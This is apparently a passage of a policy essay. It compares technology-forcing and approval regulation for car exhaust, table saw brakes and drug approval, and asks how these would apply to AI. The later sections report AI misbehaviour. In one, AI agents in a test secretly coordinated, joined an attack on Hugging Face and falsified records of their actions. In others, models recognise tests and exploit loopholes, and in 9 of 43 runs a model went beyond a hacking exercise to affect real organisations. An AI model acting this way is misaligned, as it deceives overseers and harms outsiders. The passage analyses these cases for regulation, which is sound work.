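The Clean Air Act had advantages that other technology-forcing laws may lack. Engineers could measure a car's exhaust in grams per mile before they knew how to reduce it, so Congress could set a precise limit without naming a device. Because chemical and glass companies also stood to profit from converters, progress did not depend only on carmakers. Lead ruins the catalyst, a problem carmakers could not fix themselves, and *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* describes the EPA's rules requiring unleaded petrol in cars with converters. Legal Planet's *Weakening Vehicle Standards Ignores Decades of Successful Innovation* (2018) reports that patenting in emission control surged each time the limits tightened.

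Technology-forcing fails when the goal is too far from what engineers can do at a price buyers will pay. In 1990 California ordered carmakers to sell some cars with no exhaust emissions, but had to scale the rule back because carmakers could not build them at a reasonable price. Technology-forcing is also weak when companies know that the legislature cannot close down a whole industry it depends on, because the least prepared can then wait for a reprieve. An escape clause makes waiting more attractive, since a company gets extra time by showing that it has failed. Congress tried to limit this by requiring good-faith efforts, but Ruckelshaus found it hard to tell from the companies' test reports why so many cars had failed.

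Companies may also learn to pass the test without achieving its purpose. The court doubted that ordinary drivers would pay for the maintenance that test cars received. Decades later, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the official test and reduced emissions only during it.

A legislature could try to force companies to develop AI safety techniques in the same way, by setting a limit and a deadline and letting them choose the method. It would need a quantity as measurable as grams per mile, and a test that a model could not pass if it were dangerous in ordinary use.

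### A brake that detects skin

A table saw has a motor-driven circular blade that sticks up through a flat table. The user pushes wood into it, usually by hand. About 30,000 Americans a year go to an emergency department after touching the blade. Stephen Gass, a patent attorney, developed a system that makes these injuries much less serious, and his company, SawStop, began selling it in 2004.

*Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2017), a proposal from the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), describes how a table saw brake works. The blade carries a small electrical signal. Wood hardly affects the signal, but the human body conducts electricity, so a finger on the blade changes it. A spring then drives an aluminium block into the teeth. The blade usually stops within five thousandths of a second, and its momentum pulls it below the table. The user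 then has to replace the brake cartridge and usually the blade. A rival system from Bosch fired a small charge that pushed the blade down without damaging it.

Gass and his partners had asked the commission in April 2003 to require this kind of protection. The commission opened a rulemaking in 2011, proposed a rule in 2017 by three votes to two, and published a revised proposal in 2023 by three votes to one. Like the Clean Air Act, the rule set a result and let manufacturers choose how to achieve it. It required that a saw cut no deeper than 3.5 millimetres into a probe representing a finger when the probe moved into the spinning blade at one metre per second. A cut of about that depth usually heals without surgery. In the commission's tests, SawStop's saw cut 1.5 to 2.8 millimetres into the probe and Bosch's cut 1.8 to 2.5.

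### When a voluntary standard is enough

The commission cannot require a device merely because it works. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act it must first make several findings.

- The product poses an unreasonable risk of injury, and the rule is reasonably necessary to reduce it.
- If the industry has adopted a voluntary standard for the same risk, that standard will probably not reduce the risk adequately, or firms will probably not substantially comply with it.
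- The benefits of the rule bear a reasonable relationship to its costs.
- The rule is the least burdensome one that would adequately reduce the risk.

These findings resemble the public health conditions of necessity, proportionality and least infringement. The second finding is more specific than necessity, though. The commission must rely on a voluntary standard instead of a mandate if, and only if, the standard is adequate and firms follow it.

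Table saw manufacturers followed a voluntary standard. Since 2010 it has called for a modular guard, which covers the blade with separate top and side barriers, and a riving knife, a curved plate that keeps the cut wood from pinching the blade. Underwriters Laboratories, which publishes the standard, held votes in 2015 and 2016 on requiring skin-sensing systems, and the proposal failed both times. The remaining dispute was over whether the guards reduced the risk enough.

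The commission thought modular guards had not reduced blade injuries. CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) estimated 30,100 emergency visits for these injuries in 2010 and 30,000 in 2021, with no significant trend in between. Users take guards off to see better or to make certain cuts, which leaves them unprotected. In the commission's study of accidents in 2017, the guard was not in use in 22 of the 25 cases that involved modular guards.

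The Power Tool Institute, which represents the large manufacturers, pointed to another finding from the same study, that injuries were about seven times as likely on saws without the new guards. Saws last for decades, so the benefit would take time to appear in national figures. The institute calculates in *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule* that yearly injuries fell by 9.3 per cent between 2002–06 and 2016–21.

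The commission replied that careful people might be more likely to buy new saws, and that nobody knew which type of guard was involved in a fifth of the injuries. The institute's own figure also counts against it. The commission found that most saws had come to have the new guards. If even half had them, and the guards really cut the risk to a seventh, injuries should have fallen by about 43 per cent. The guards probably help a little, but much less than the study implied. The law does not say how much reduction is "adequate", so the decision is largely up to whoever sits on the commission.

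### The benefits and costs of requiring the brake

The 2023 estimate started from a total of 49,176 blade injuries in 2017. Hospital emergency departments treated about 26,500 of them, and a statistical model gave an estimate of 22,675 treated elsewhere. The commission valued the injuries at $3.97 billion a year, or about $80,650 each. Pain and suffering, which it valued using jury awards, made up 69 per cent of that total. Amputations were 9 per cent of the injuries and 55 per cent of the cost.

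Staff then divided the cost among the saws in use and added it up over each saw's life, discounted at 3 per cent a year. They assumed that the brake would prevent 90 per cent of this cost, allowing for hands that move unusually fast and for users who switch the system off, as they must to cut metal or very wet wood. SawStop reported no severe injuries in more than 7,000 activations, but that figure comes from the seller. Staff weighed the benefit against the extra manufacturing cost, replacement cartridges, and the loss to people who would no longer buy a saw at the higher price.

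| Per saw, in 2021 dollars | Bench saw (portable) | Contractor saw (mid-sized) | Cabinet saw (largest) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of injuries per year | $411 | $437 | $760 |
| Cost of injuries over the saw's life | $3,503 | $5,750 | $12,865 |
| Benefit if the brake prevents 90% | $3,153 | $5,175 | $11,579 |
| Added cost | $338–1,210 | $531–1,376 | $576–1,276 |
| Net benefit | $1,943–2,815 | $3,799–4,644 | $10,303–11,003 |
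| Saws sold per year under the rule | 220,000–419,000 | 55,000–70,000 | 46,000–51,000 |
| Total net benefit per year | $427m–1,180m | $209m–325m | $476m–563m |

The bottom row totals $1.11 billion to $2.07 billion a year. The commission announced $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion because its final table left out its own 90 per cent assumption and subtracted the costs from the full cost of injuries. The error does not change the conclusion. For bench saws, the brake would have to prevent only about 10 to 35 per cent of the cost of injuries to pay for itself.

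The baseline matters more, because the estimate spreads all injuries over all saws, old and new, while someone who buys a saw today would get the new guard even without the rule. Suppose again that half of bench saws have the new guards and are seven times safer. Injuries on a new saw would then cost about $103 a year instead of $411, and the brake would save about $790 over the saw's life. The result would be between a gain of $450 and a loss of $420 per saw. CPSC conceded that under the study's finding, benefits "would not be strongly negative and could be positive". In the formula for the gain from a mandate, the baseline is the term for what voluntary action already achieves, and here it could determine whether the mandate produces a gain or a loss.

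The Power Tool Institute cites an outside review that found a net loss of $388 million a year. The review halved the estimated cost of injuries and concluded that the commission had underestimated the burden on manufacturers and buyers by 60 to 80 per cent.

### Price, choice and patents

Manufacturers objected first to the price. The median bench saw costs about $250, and the commission expected the price of the cheapest models to more than double, to $400 or more. It also expected total sales to fall by 17 to 50 per cent. The institute predicted that bench saw prices would rise by $900 to $1,000, and warned that people would turn to more dangerous methods, such as clamping a hand-held circular saw upside down. The commission accepted that some might do so and that this would reduce the benefits. But it replied that the benefits would exceed the costs even if the rule were only 70 per cent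 effective, and that prices should start to fall after about five years. SawStop's cheapest saw costs about $900, but SawStop has almost no competitors in this technology, so its price is a poor guide to prices under a general requirement.

The institute also argued that people take more risks with a safer saw. Its evidence was that SawStop users touch the blade nearly five times as often as others. This comparison is unreliable, because SawStop users have to buy a new cartridge after each activation, while manufacturers never hear about most accidents on other saws. The institute's members heard of 25 injuries on their bench saws in six years, while the commission estimated almost 30,000 bench saw injuries in one year across the whole market.

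The consumer choice argument was stronger. Anyone willing to pay could already buy a saw with the brake, and many woodworkers, including some who owned one, told the commission that others should be free to decline. The harm falls mainly on the user, so critics could call the rule paternalistic. The federal office that represents small businesses proposed a milder rule, which would have let manufacturers keep selling ordinary saws as long as they also sold a model with the brake. The commission answered that tired or distracted users are not simply reckless, and that the milder rule would prevent only some of the injuries. Both points are true, but they do not answer the objection that buyers may knowingly accept a risk to themselves.

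Patents caused the most trouble. According to the institute, Gass has about 75 active American patents on the technology. In January 2017 the US International Trade Commission, acting on a complaint from SawStop, barred imports of Bosch's saw for infringing two patents. In May 2024 SawStop sued Felder, an Austrian firm whose saw the CPSC had cited as evidence that alternatives existed. SawStop had once offered licences for 8 per cent of the retail price, and later offered to let everyone use one important patent if the rule took effect. Manufacturers pointed out that it had many others, some lasting into the 2030s, and had not promised to license them on fair terms. They argued that the rule did not specify a device but would in effect require SawStop's.

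The commission's main response was to propose waiting three years before enforcing the rule, so that patents could expire and rivals could develop their own systems or negotiate licences. It has no power to license patents or control prices. It left royalties out of its estimate of the rule's costs because they move money from one firm to another. That is correct for society as a whole, but a small manufacturer that licenses the technology still has to pay its competitor.

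One commissioner thought the patent problem was exaggerated. In a statement, CPSC's *Historic Table Saw Rule Could Provide Greatest Net Benefits of Any Rule* (2023), the commissioner noted that the institute's own members had jointly developed a skin-sensing system, and suggested that they held it back partly for fear of lawsuits. If a company sells one safer saw, people injured while using its other saws can use that as an argument against it. If this is right, a safety requirement for all saws could help manufacturers too, since none would have to sell safer saws before its competitors did.

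### The withdrawal

Under new leadership, the commission announced in August 2025 that it would drop the rule. Its acting chairman, Peter Feldman, rejected rules that "diminish consumer choice or hand unfair market advantages to foreign competitors" (CPSC, 2025). A German company has owned SawStop since 2017. In September the Federal Trade Commission also called for the rule to be dropped, arguing that it would harm competition. The National Consumers League replied that the rule favoured no particular technology (Adams, *Consumer group blasts FTC for 'undermining table saw safety standards'*). That was true of the rule's text, but SawStop was the only firm selling such saws to ordinary American buyers when the CPSC published the rule.

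The formal withdrawal took effect on 29 September 2025. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) contains no new evidence on injuries and no finding that the guards are adequate. It states that the commission no longer intends to issue a final rule and would have to publish a new proposal if it changed its mind.

### What decided each case

In these two cases, an effective technique was neither necessary nor sufficient for a mandate. Congress set the exhaust limits before any catalytic converter had lasted 50,000 miles, although the limits could not take full effect until one did. The commission gave up on the table saw rule 21 years after the brake went on sale, even though few people still disputed that the brake worked.

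Exhaust harmed strangers, so consumer choice was a weak objection to limits, whereas a saw mostly injures the person who chose to use it. Several suppliers competed to make converters, but one firm controlled the main patents on the saw brake. An AI safeguard owned by a single laboratory would raise the same difficulty and strengthen the charge that AI rules favour large firms. A legislature could address this by securing a licence on fair terms before requiring the safeguard. The standards bodies behind the voluntary saw standard already expect patent holders to license on fair terms, but the commission has no such policy.

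The two laws also put the burden of acting on different parties. Congress wrote the exhaust limits into the statute, so they would apply unless a carmaker asked for more time and proved that it needed it. The saw rule would take effect only if the commission made every finding, defended it and kept a majority through several changes of leadership. The commission dropped the rule with a short notice. A legislature that lets an AI regulator require a test "if necessary" is following the saw law, and a company that doesn't want the requirement only has to wait.

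## Drug approval as a model for AI

A new medicine cannot be sold until its maker has convinced the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is safe and that it works, whereas a table saw without a brake can be sold unless regulators act. People who propose approval regulation for AI usually have the FDA's system in mind. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, said on a podcast in autumn 2026 that drug companies do "about $1 billion worth of work" to convince the FDA, and that a similar process was the least AI should have, according to Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*. Politicians use the comparison more loosely. Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, applied it in spring 2026 to a planned executive order, although the draft expressly ruled out compulsory licensing (Görgen 2026, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI'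 Proposal*).

### The laws of 1938 and 1962

Under the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, federal officials could remove bad medicines from sale, but the law did not require testing before sale. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug that worked well against streptococcal infections, by dissolving it in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, and sent out 633 shipments. According to Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, a few simple animal tests would have shown that it was deadly, and medical journals had already reported that the solvent could damage the kidneys. *Elixirs, diluents* counts 105 deaths. Many of the victims were children with sore throats.

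It was legal to sell an untested poison, so the FDA could seize the medicine only for misbranding, because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol and it contained none. Almost all of the agency's 239 inspectors and chemists went looking for salesmen, pharmacists and patients, and recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons. The remaining six gallons had caused all the deaths. The company's owner denied responsibility, saying there had been no error in the manufacture.

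Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the following year. According to the FDA's history of the law, a manufacturer now had to prove that a new drug was safe before selling it. The agency had at most 180 days to refuse.

The 1962 law began as an attempt to stop companies from charging high prices for drugs of little value. Senator Estes Kefauver held hearings from 1959, where a drug company's former medical director testified that firms marketed many of their failures. Doctors chose the drugs and patients paid for them, so doctors had little reason to question the advertising. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, doubts that Congress would have acted without thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe deformities in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the 1938 law, but some American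 doctors had received it for experimental use, which the government barely supervised.

The Drug Amendments of 1962 put such trials under the FDA's control and abolished the 180-day limit. They also required companies to prove that a drug works as claimed. This requirement had little to do with thalidomide, whose problem was safety, and it became the most disputed part of the law.

### Why a power to refuse produces evidence

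In *An FDA for AI?*, Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell (2024) examine whether the FDA's drug approval system would suit AI. Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA. They define approval regulation as the power to require a firm to run tests, combined with the power to decide from the results whether the firm may go ahead.

Without regulation, companies would often launch drugs on less evidence than the FDA wants. Because the FDA can refuse approval, they keep testing until they expect to pass. The trials therefore account for much more of the system's cost than the FDA's decision does. The FDA can also influence how companies run their trials, because it won't accept results it doesn't trust. Patents make the newest drugs the most profitable, so companies keep returning with new products, and even a rich company needs the FDA to think well of its next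 application.

Companies have a much weaker incentive to test a drug once the FDA has approved it. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, whose makers had agreed to run 85 studies after approval. Five years later, the makers had fulfilled 26 of these commitments, or 31 per cent.

AI developers compete mainly on their latest model and will soon want to release another, so a regulator who could refuse the next one would have considerable influence over how they test, as drug regulators do with drug companies.

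### Peltzman's estimate

Sam Peltzman, then an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, asked whether patients had gained from the 1962 law. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs a year containing a new chemical compound from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used data from the years up to 1962 to build a statistical model that estimated the number of new drugs mainly from the size of the market. The model predicted about 41 a year for the later period, so he attributed the whole decline to the law.

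Fewer new drugs could still have been an improvement if the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman reasoned that doctors would eventually stop prescribing drugs that didn't work, so if useless drugs had been common before 1962, the average drug from that period should have lost sales over time. But drugs introduced in 1960–62 had 8.3 per cent of the prescriptions in their categories after one year and the same share after four. He concluded that patients had wasted little money on useless drugs and had lost much more from good drugs that never reached them. He estimated the net loss at $330 million to $400 million a year, roughly the effect of a 5 to 10 per cent tax on prescriptions. In his view, an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have done about as well as the FDA's review.

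His larger study also found that the law had doubled the cost of developing a drug, according to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976). The economist Milton Friedman publicised the results in *Newsweek*, and critics of the FDA still rely on them.

There is fairly good evidence that the law reduced the number of new drugs, though Peltzman probably overstated the reduction. New drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Measured from 27, the later average of 16 is a fall of 40 per cent instead of 61. Peltzman's model accounts for the earlier fall and predicts a recovery, but he estimated it from only 15 yearly observations. A comparison with Britain supports him in part. The number of new drugs reaching the American market roughly halved relative to the British one, from 1.13 times as many in 1960–61 to 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

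His claim that the quality of new drugs did not improve is much weaker because it assumes that doctors can tell from experience whether a drug works. Many patients recover without treatment, so researchers need trials with a control group. Steady sales don't prove that a drug works, since doctors and patients may not have discovered that it doesn't. Reason magazine, which admired the study, expected the FDA's defenders to attack this assumption.

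Some of Peltzman's data also point the other way. Of the 80 new drugs from 1960–62 that the American Medical Association had evaluated, Peltzman classed 8 as ineffective or unproven, compared with 2 of 94 from 1964–70. He gave this little weight because the difference could be due to chance and because, by his estimate, the money wasted was still about a third of the benefit from new drugs. With so few drugs, the figures can't establish or rule out an improvement.

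A review of older drugs provided stronger evidence against Peltzman. The 1962 law also applied to drugs that the FDA had approved since 1938 on safety alone, and the agency asked the National Academy of Sciences to assess them. By 1984 the FDA had dealt with 3,443 products and found 1,051 ineffective. Peltzman's main estimate would have missed many useless products because it left out new combinations of existing drugs, the products that the medical association's reviewers criticised most. His article also left out any gain in safety, which he covered in his larger study.

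The 1962 law therefore seems to have removed some useless drugs but also prevented or delayed some good ones. Peltzman's lasting contribution was to count the second effect. In the formula for the gain from a mandate, that effect is part of C, the cost of the measure including delay.

### Two errors a regulator can make

A regulator can approve a product that does harm, or it can refuse or delay one that would have helped. If it demands more evidence, it will approve fewer harmful products. But collecting the evidence takes time, and people who need a helpful product go without it in the meantime.

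Suppose ten new drugs are ready for sale. Nine of them would each save 1,000 lives a year, and the tenth would kill 5,000 people before doctors noticed. Another year of trials would identify the dangerous drug and prevent those 5,000 deaths, but 9,000 people would die waiting for the other nine. If the dangerous drug would kill 20,000 people, the same trials would save 11,000 lives on balance.

The harm from delaying a good drug is harder to see than the harm from approving a dangerous one. The parents of a child injured by thalidomide know what caused the injury and whom to blame. People who die while a drug that might have saved them is on trial are recorded as dying of their disease, and their families may never learn that the drug existed. Officials are also more likely to face a Senate hearing for approving a dangerous drug than for taking an extra year, so they have a reason to be more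 cautious than the public interest requires. The advocacy text *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) argues that, for this reason, the FDA does more harm than good overall. Part of its case is that "off-label" prescribing, in which doctors prescribe approved drugs for purposes the FDA has not reviewed, is nearly unregulated and works well.

An AI regulator would face the same temptation to be too cautious, because nobody could count the medicines or cheaper services that people would have developed with a blocked model. But wrongly approving a model could cause much more harm than wrongly approving any drug, and the harm could be harder to undo. Inspectors recovered almost 98 per cent of the elixir in 1937, but if a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), nobody can recover the copies. The case for accepting delay is therefore stronger for AI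 than for drugs if there is a real chance of very large harm and the regulator's tests can detect it.

### What approval assumes

Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval works for drugs because of several conditions that people rarely notice. The regulator can identify the product and the firm, measure the risks, confirm that the tests took place, and detect anyone who develops or sells the product without permission.

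Every pill of a drug contains the same molecule, so researchers can pool the experience of thousands of patients and apply the result to the next one. A frontier AI model changes after release. Its developer updates it, and customers can train it further or connect it to tools that give it new abilities. A regulator would have to decide which changes require a new approval. If every change did, developers would delay even repairs. If few did, the approved model might soon differ from the one in use.

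The FDA evaluates a drug for the particular illnesses its maker claims it treats. A general-purpose model has no comparable list of intended uses, so nearly all of its uses would be off-label in the FDA's terms. A doctor who prescribes a drug off-label at least knows the patient and bears some responsibility for the result, but most people use chatbots without a professional involved.

The largest difference between drugs and AI models is in how well their risks can be measured. Researchers know that many drugs strain the liver, and they can detect the damage and estimate how often it occurs. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a certain side effect, the true rate is below 1 in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence. (The rule of thumb is to divide three by the number of patients.) An AI developer can run many more tests, but even three million runs without a failure leave open a failure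 rate of one in a million, which would mean 1,000 failures in a billion uses. The rule also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of later use. This is less likely to hold for AI models than for drugs, because some users deliberately search for requests that defeat the safeguards.

Researchers have no sample from which to estimate the risk of the worst AI harms. They can give a drug to some patients and a placebo to others, because a side effect in one patient rarely affects the rest. They cannot run a similar trial of an AI model that could harm the whole world, because no unaffected group would be left for comparison. Carpenter and Ezell refer to the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risks with known probabilities from uncertainty, where people can list the possible events but cannot say how likely they are. With AI, even the list may be incomplete. Carpenter and Ezell note that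 the stress tests of American financial institutions before the 2008 crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. People who look for dangers in AI models also tend to test for what they have already imagined.

The main similarity between drug companies and AI developers is that there are few of them and they are well known. Training a frontier model is so expensive that few companies can do it, and the owners of large data centres could report unusually big training runs. Smaller firms that modify a model are harder to find and often lack the information to test it properly. Regulators also know less about what happens inside AI companies than inside drug companies or banks. The FDA has to clear a new drug before researchers test it on people, and American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. AI companies do much of their testing in private.

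A company could also avoid approval by moving to a country that doesn't require it. This is a bigger problem for a model that anyone can download than for pills. The history of drug regulation is somewhat reassuring, because European governments long had weaker rules than the United States but moved towards the American standard, and many observers now consider the European rules stricter.

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approving frontier models may not exist yet, and that measuring catastrophic risk is perhaps the greatest obstacle. They do not consider this obstacle permanent. The FDA's methods developed over most of a century, along with pharmacology and statistics, and they expect lighter rules, such as incident reporting, to provide some of the missing knowledge about AI.

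### Tests that do not decide anything

A more basic objection is that a test should never serve as a permit. Depp makes this case in *Certified Uncertain*, an essay published in September 2026 by the Committee for Justice, a Washington advocacy group. He argues that tests are good at finding faults but cannot prove there are none. His main example is a security test that OpenAI ran in July 2026 with tens of thousands of AI agents, which were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some agents also falsified records of their actions. The test revealed a serious fault, but after six days on site, outside investigators had only preliminary answers.

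Depp prefers to borrow from the rules for drug factories, which rest on the principle that a manufacturer has to build quality into a product and cannot add it by testing the finished product. AI developers would write an assurance case (another name for a safety case) for each use and keep revising it, and customers, insurers and competing auditors would challenge it. He fears that a government certificate would protect large companies, since they can most easily afford the paperwork. Some evidence from the drug industry supports this. Grabowski and Vernon found in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* that innovation became more concentrated in large multinational firms, and that regulation had been a major cause of the higher costs and risks. Depp also warns that a certificate might protect companies in court. The Supreme Court has ruled that FDA approval of a medical device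 blocks some lawsuits over its design.

Depp is right that no test can prove a model safe, but he acknowledges that the same is true of drugs. Drug approval requires only enough evidence to justify a decision. His alternative does little to protect people who aren't customers, because customers mostly protect themselves and an insurer will care about outsiders only as far as a court could make the company pay them. In 1937, the risk to its reputation did not persuade Massengill to test its elixir on a few animals. The factory rules he admires are compulsory, although manufacturers may choose how to meet them.

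A company can ignore a bad result if there are no consequences. Hatheway (2026) made this point in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, about a proposed federal review that might not stop any release. She argued that reviewing a model "without consequence" is not meaningful oversight, and that safety should not depend on which chief executive is in charge. The unfinished studies of approved drugs support her argument, since the companies had promised to do them and the FDA had given up its strongest means of pressure.

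A law could also stop short of a veto and require a company to fix the fault, add a safeguard or report the result, with a fine if it does nothing. The tests would still serve to find faults, as Depp wants, but companies would be less free to ignore the results. These duties would not be enough for a model that could do irreversible harm on its first day, and Congress has considered powers to block a release in that case.

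A veto needs a published standard, or the regulator will tend to refuse everything. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* in June 2026, after the government had restricted access to new models, that nobody knew what a company had to show, so the answer to every request would be no. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a way round this. Developers would at first submit models for review voluntarily, and would have to pass only once the tests had proved effective, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Carpenter and Ezell also favour learning from lighter rules first, but they warn that a severe enough accident in the meantime could be hard to recover from.

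## What AI safety tests and safeguards can show today

Demis Hassabis wants to require developers to pass tests once the tests have proved effective, so someone has to judge when they have. Tests and safeguards need to be judged separately because, as in medical screening, a test that finds a danger helps only if there is a remedy.

### One test from start to finish

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested more than 30 frontier systems, published the results of its hardest hacking test on 1 December 2026. The results are a good example of how evaluators go from a feared harm to a decision about a model.

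Evaluators start with a threat, in this case that someone could tell a model to break into a company's network and the model could do the rest on its own. OpenAI, whose models AISI tested, includes this danger in its safety framework. Under that framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a goal.

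The evaluators then need tasks that resemble the threat. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps built a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, called Zero Energy. It imitates a company doing sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research areas, encrypted or signed internal traffic and automatic protection on its computers. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it had no deliberate weakness for the model to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that each model started on a computer that could reach the network but had no login for it. AISI told the model only to gain administrative control of the research area.

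Evaluators also have to draw out a model's full ability, a process called elicitation, because a real attacker would try to do the same. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards and let them work for a long time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and used 73 million tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes. Budgets strongly affect how models perform in these tests. On an earlier 32-step range, AISI plotted the number of steps each model completed against the tokens it had spent, up to 100 million. Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish that range, did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

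| Model | Result on Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Never solved | – | – |

The evaluators then compare the result with the threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI thought the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. Meeting either part of OpenAI's definition is enough for that rating. The results fit the second part well, since the models received only a goal and had to invent techniques to reach it. The evidence on the first part, unknown flaws in real systems, is more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes an outside evaluator's tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved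 39 per cent of the hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17 per cent, but neither solved any in the top "Elite" class.

While preparing to release an Astra model, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out the "Critical" level, and it increased its testing of safeguards and security controls. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November with those safeguards on. AISI had tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November but published its results about two weeks after the launch. OpenAI therefore made the decision to rely on safeguards instead of withholding the model, and the public could not compare that decision with AISI's evidence at the time.

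### What the tests have established

The December result shows that a model can break into a fairly well-defended network cheaply and on its own. AISI cautioned that the network had no human defenders and no cloud services, which most real companies use. One important Windows protection was also off, and a faulty router setting gave the models better access than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

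OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish the earlier range. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently. A company can therefore build a dangerous model without trying to, and it will not know unless somebody tests the model.

The nonprofit evaluator METR measures progress more generally, mainly by time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of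 tasks with checkable answers. They did much worse where success depended on judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports.

The speed of AI progress is better established than the level of ability at any one time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with allowance for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon might really be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, adds that going from 3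 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A legal limit written in hours would therefore be less precise than it looked, but a duty to report the figure could still help a government track how fast AI is improving.

### Why a reassuring result is weak evidence

A model that breaks into a network clearly has the ability to do so, but a model that fails may have it too. If a model fails all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If the true rate is 10 per cent, ten attempts will all fail about a third of the time, but an attacker who pays for thirty has a 96 per cent chance of at least one success. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median price, thirty attempts would cost about $5,000.

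The evaluators may also have failed to get the best performance out of the models. AISI noted that better supporting software, bigger budgets or a human partner could improve on its results, and it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. It described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

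Some models can tell when they are being tested. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, found that this had become more common and that models also exploited loopholes in tests. It concluded that dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the same problem among its limitations and adds that the company's models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes. Repeating a test doesn't solve this problem, because a model that recognises one test run will probably recognise the next.

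Tests also become obsolete. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Two models solved it the first time AISI used it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, points out that Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether models can automate research have saturated, meaning that scores are now too high to reveal further progress. Replacing tests is expensive, since timing two people on each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would require paying for 3,200 hours of skilled work. A test named in a statute may be obsolete before the statute takes effect, so a legislature would do better to name a body that keeps the tests up to date.

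Other researchers often can't repeat the results of AI safety tests. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues argue in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) that the most important safety claims are often the hardest to check. A company may state that outside experts found its model gave no serious help with biological weapons, but it almost never publishes the test procedure or its reasons for choosing the threshold. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports Anthropic's warning that scores can also change with small choices, such as whether questions are multiple-choice and how the answers are ordered.

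Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that some test materials are too dangerous to publish. They propose that a confidential panel or approved auditors check those materials, and that researchers who can't allow such checks make weaker claims. Their proposal is for a scientific conference, but a regulator could apply the same rule by accepting a secret test only if its own staff or an auditor could rerun it.

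Safety tests can themselves cause harm. In a hacking exercise that AISI ran in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 had internet access and no cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests. A law that requires many more tests would also need containment rules to keep the tests from adding to the harm they are meant to prevent.

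### Two reviews of Anthropic's risk report

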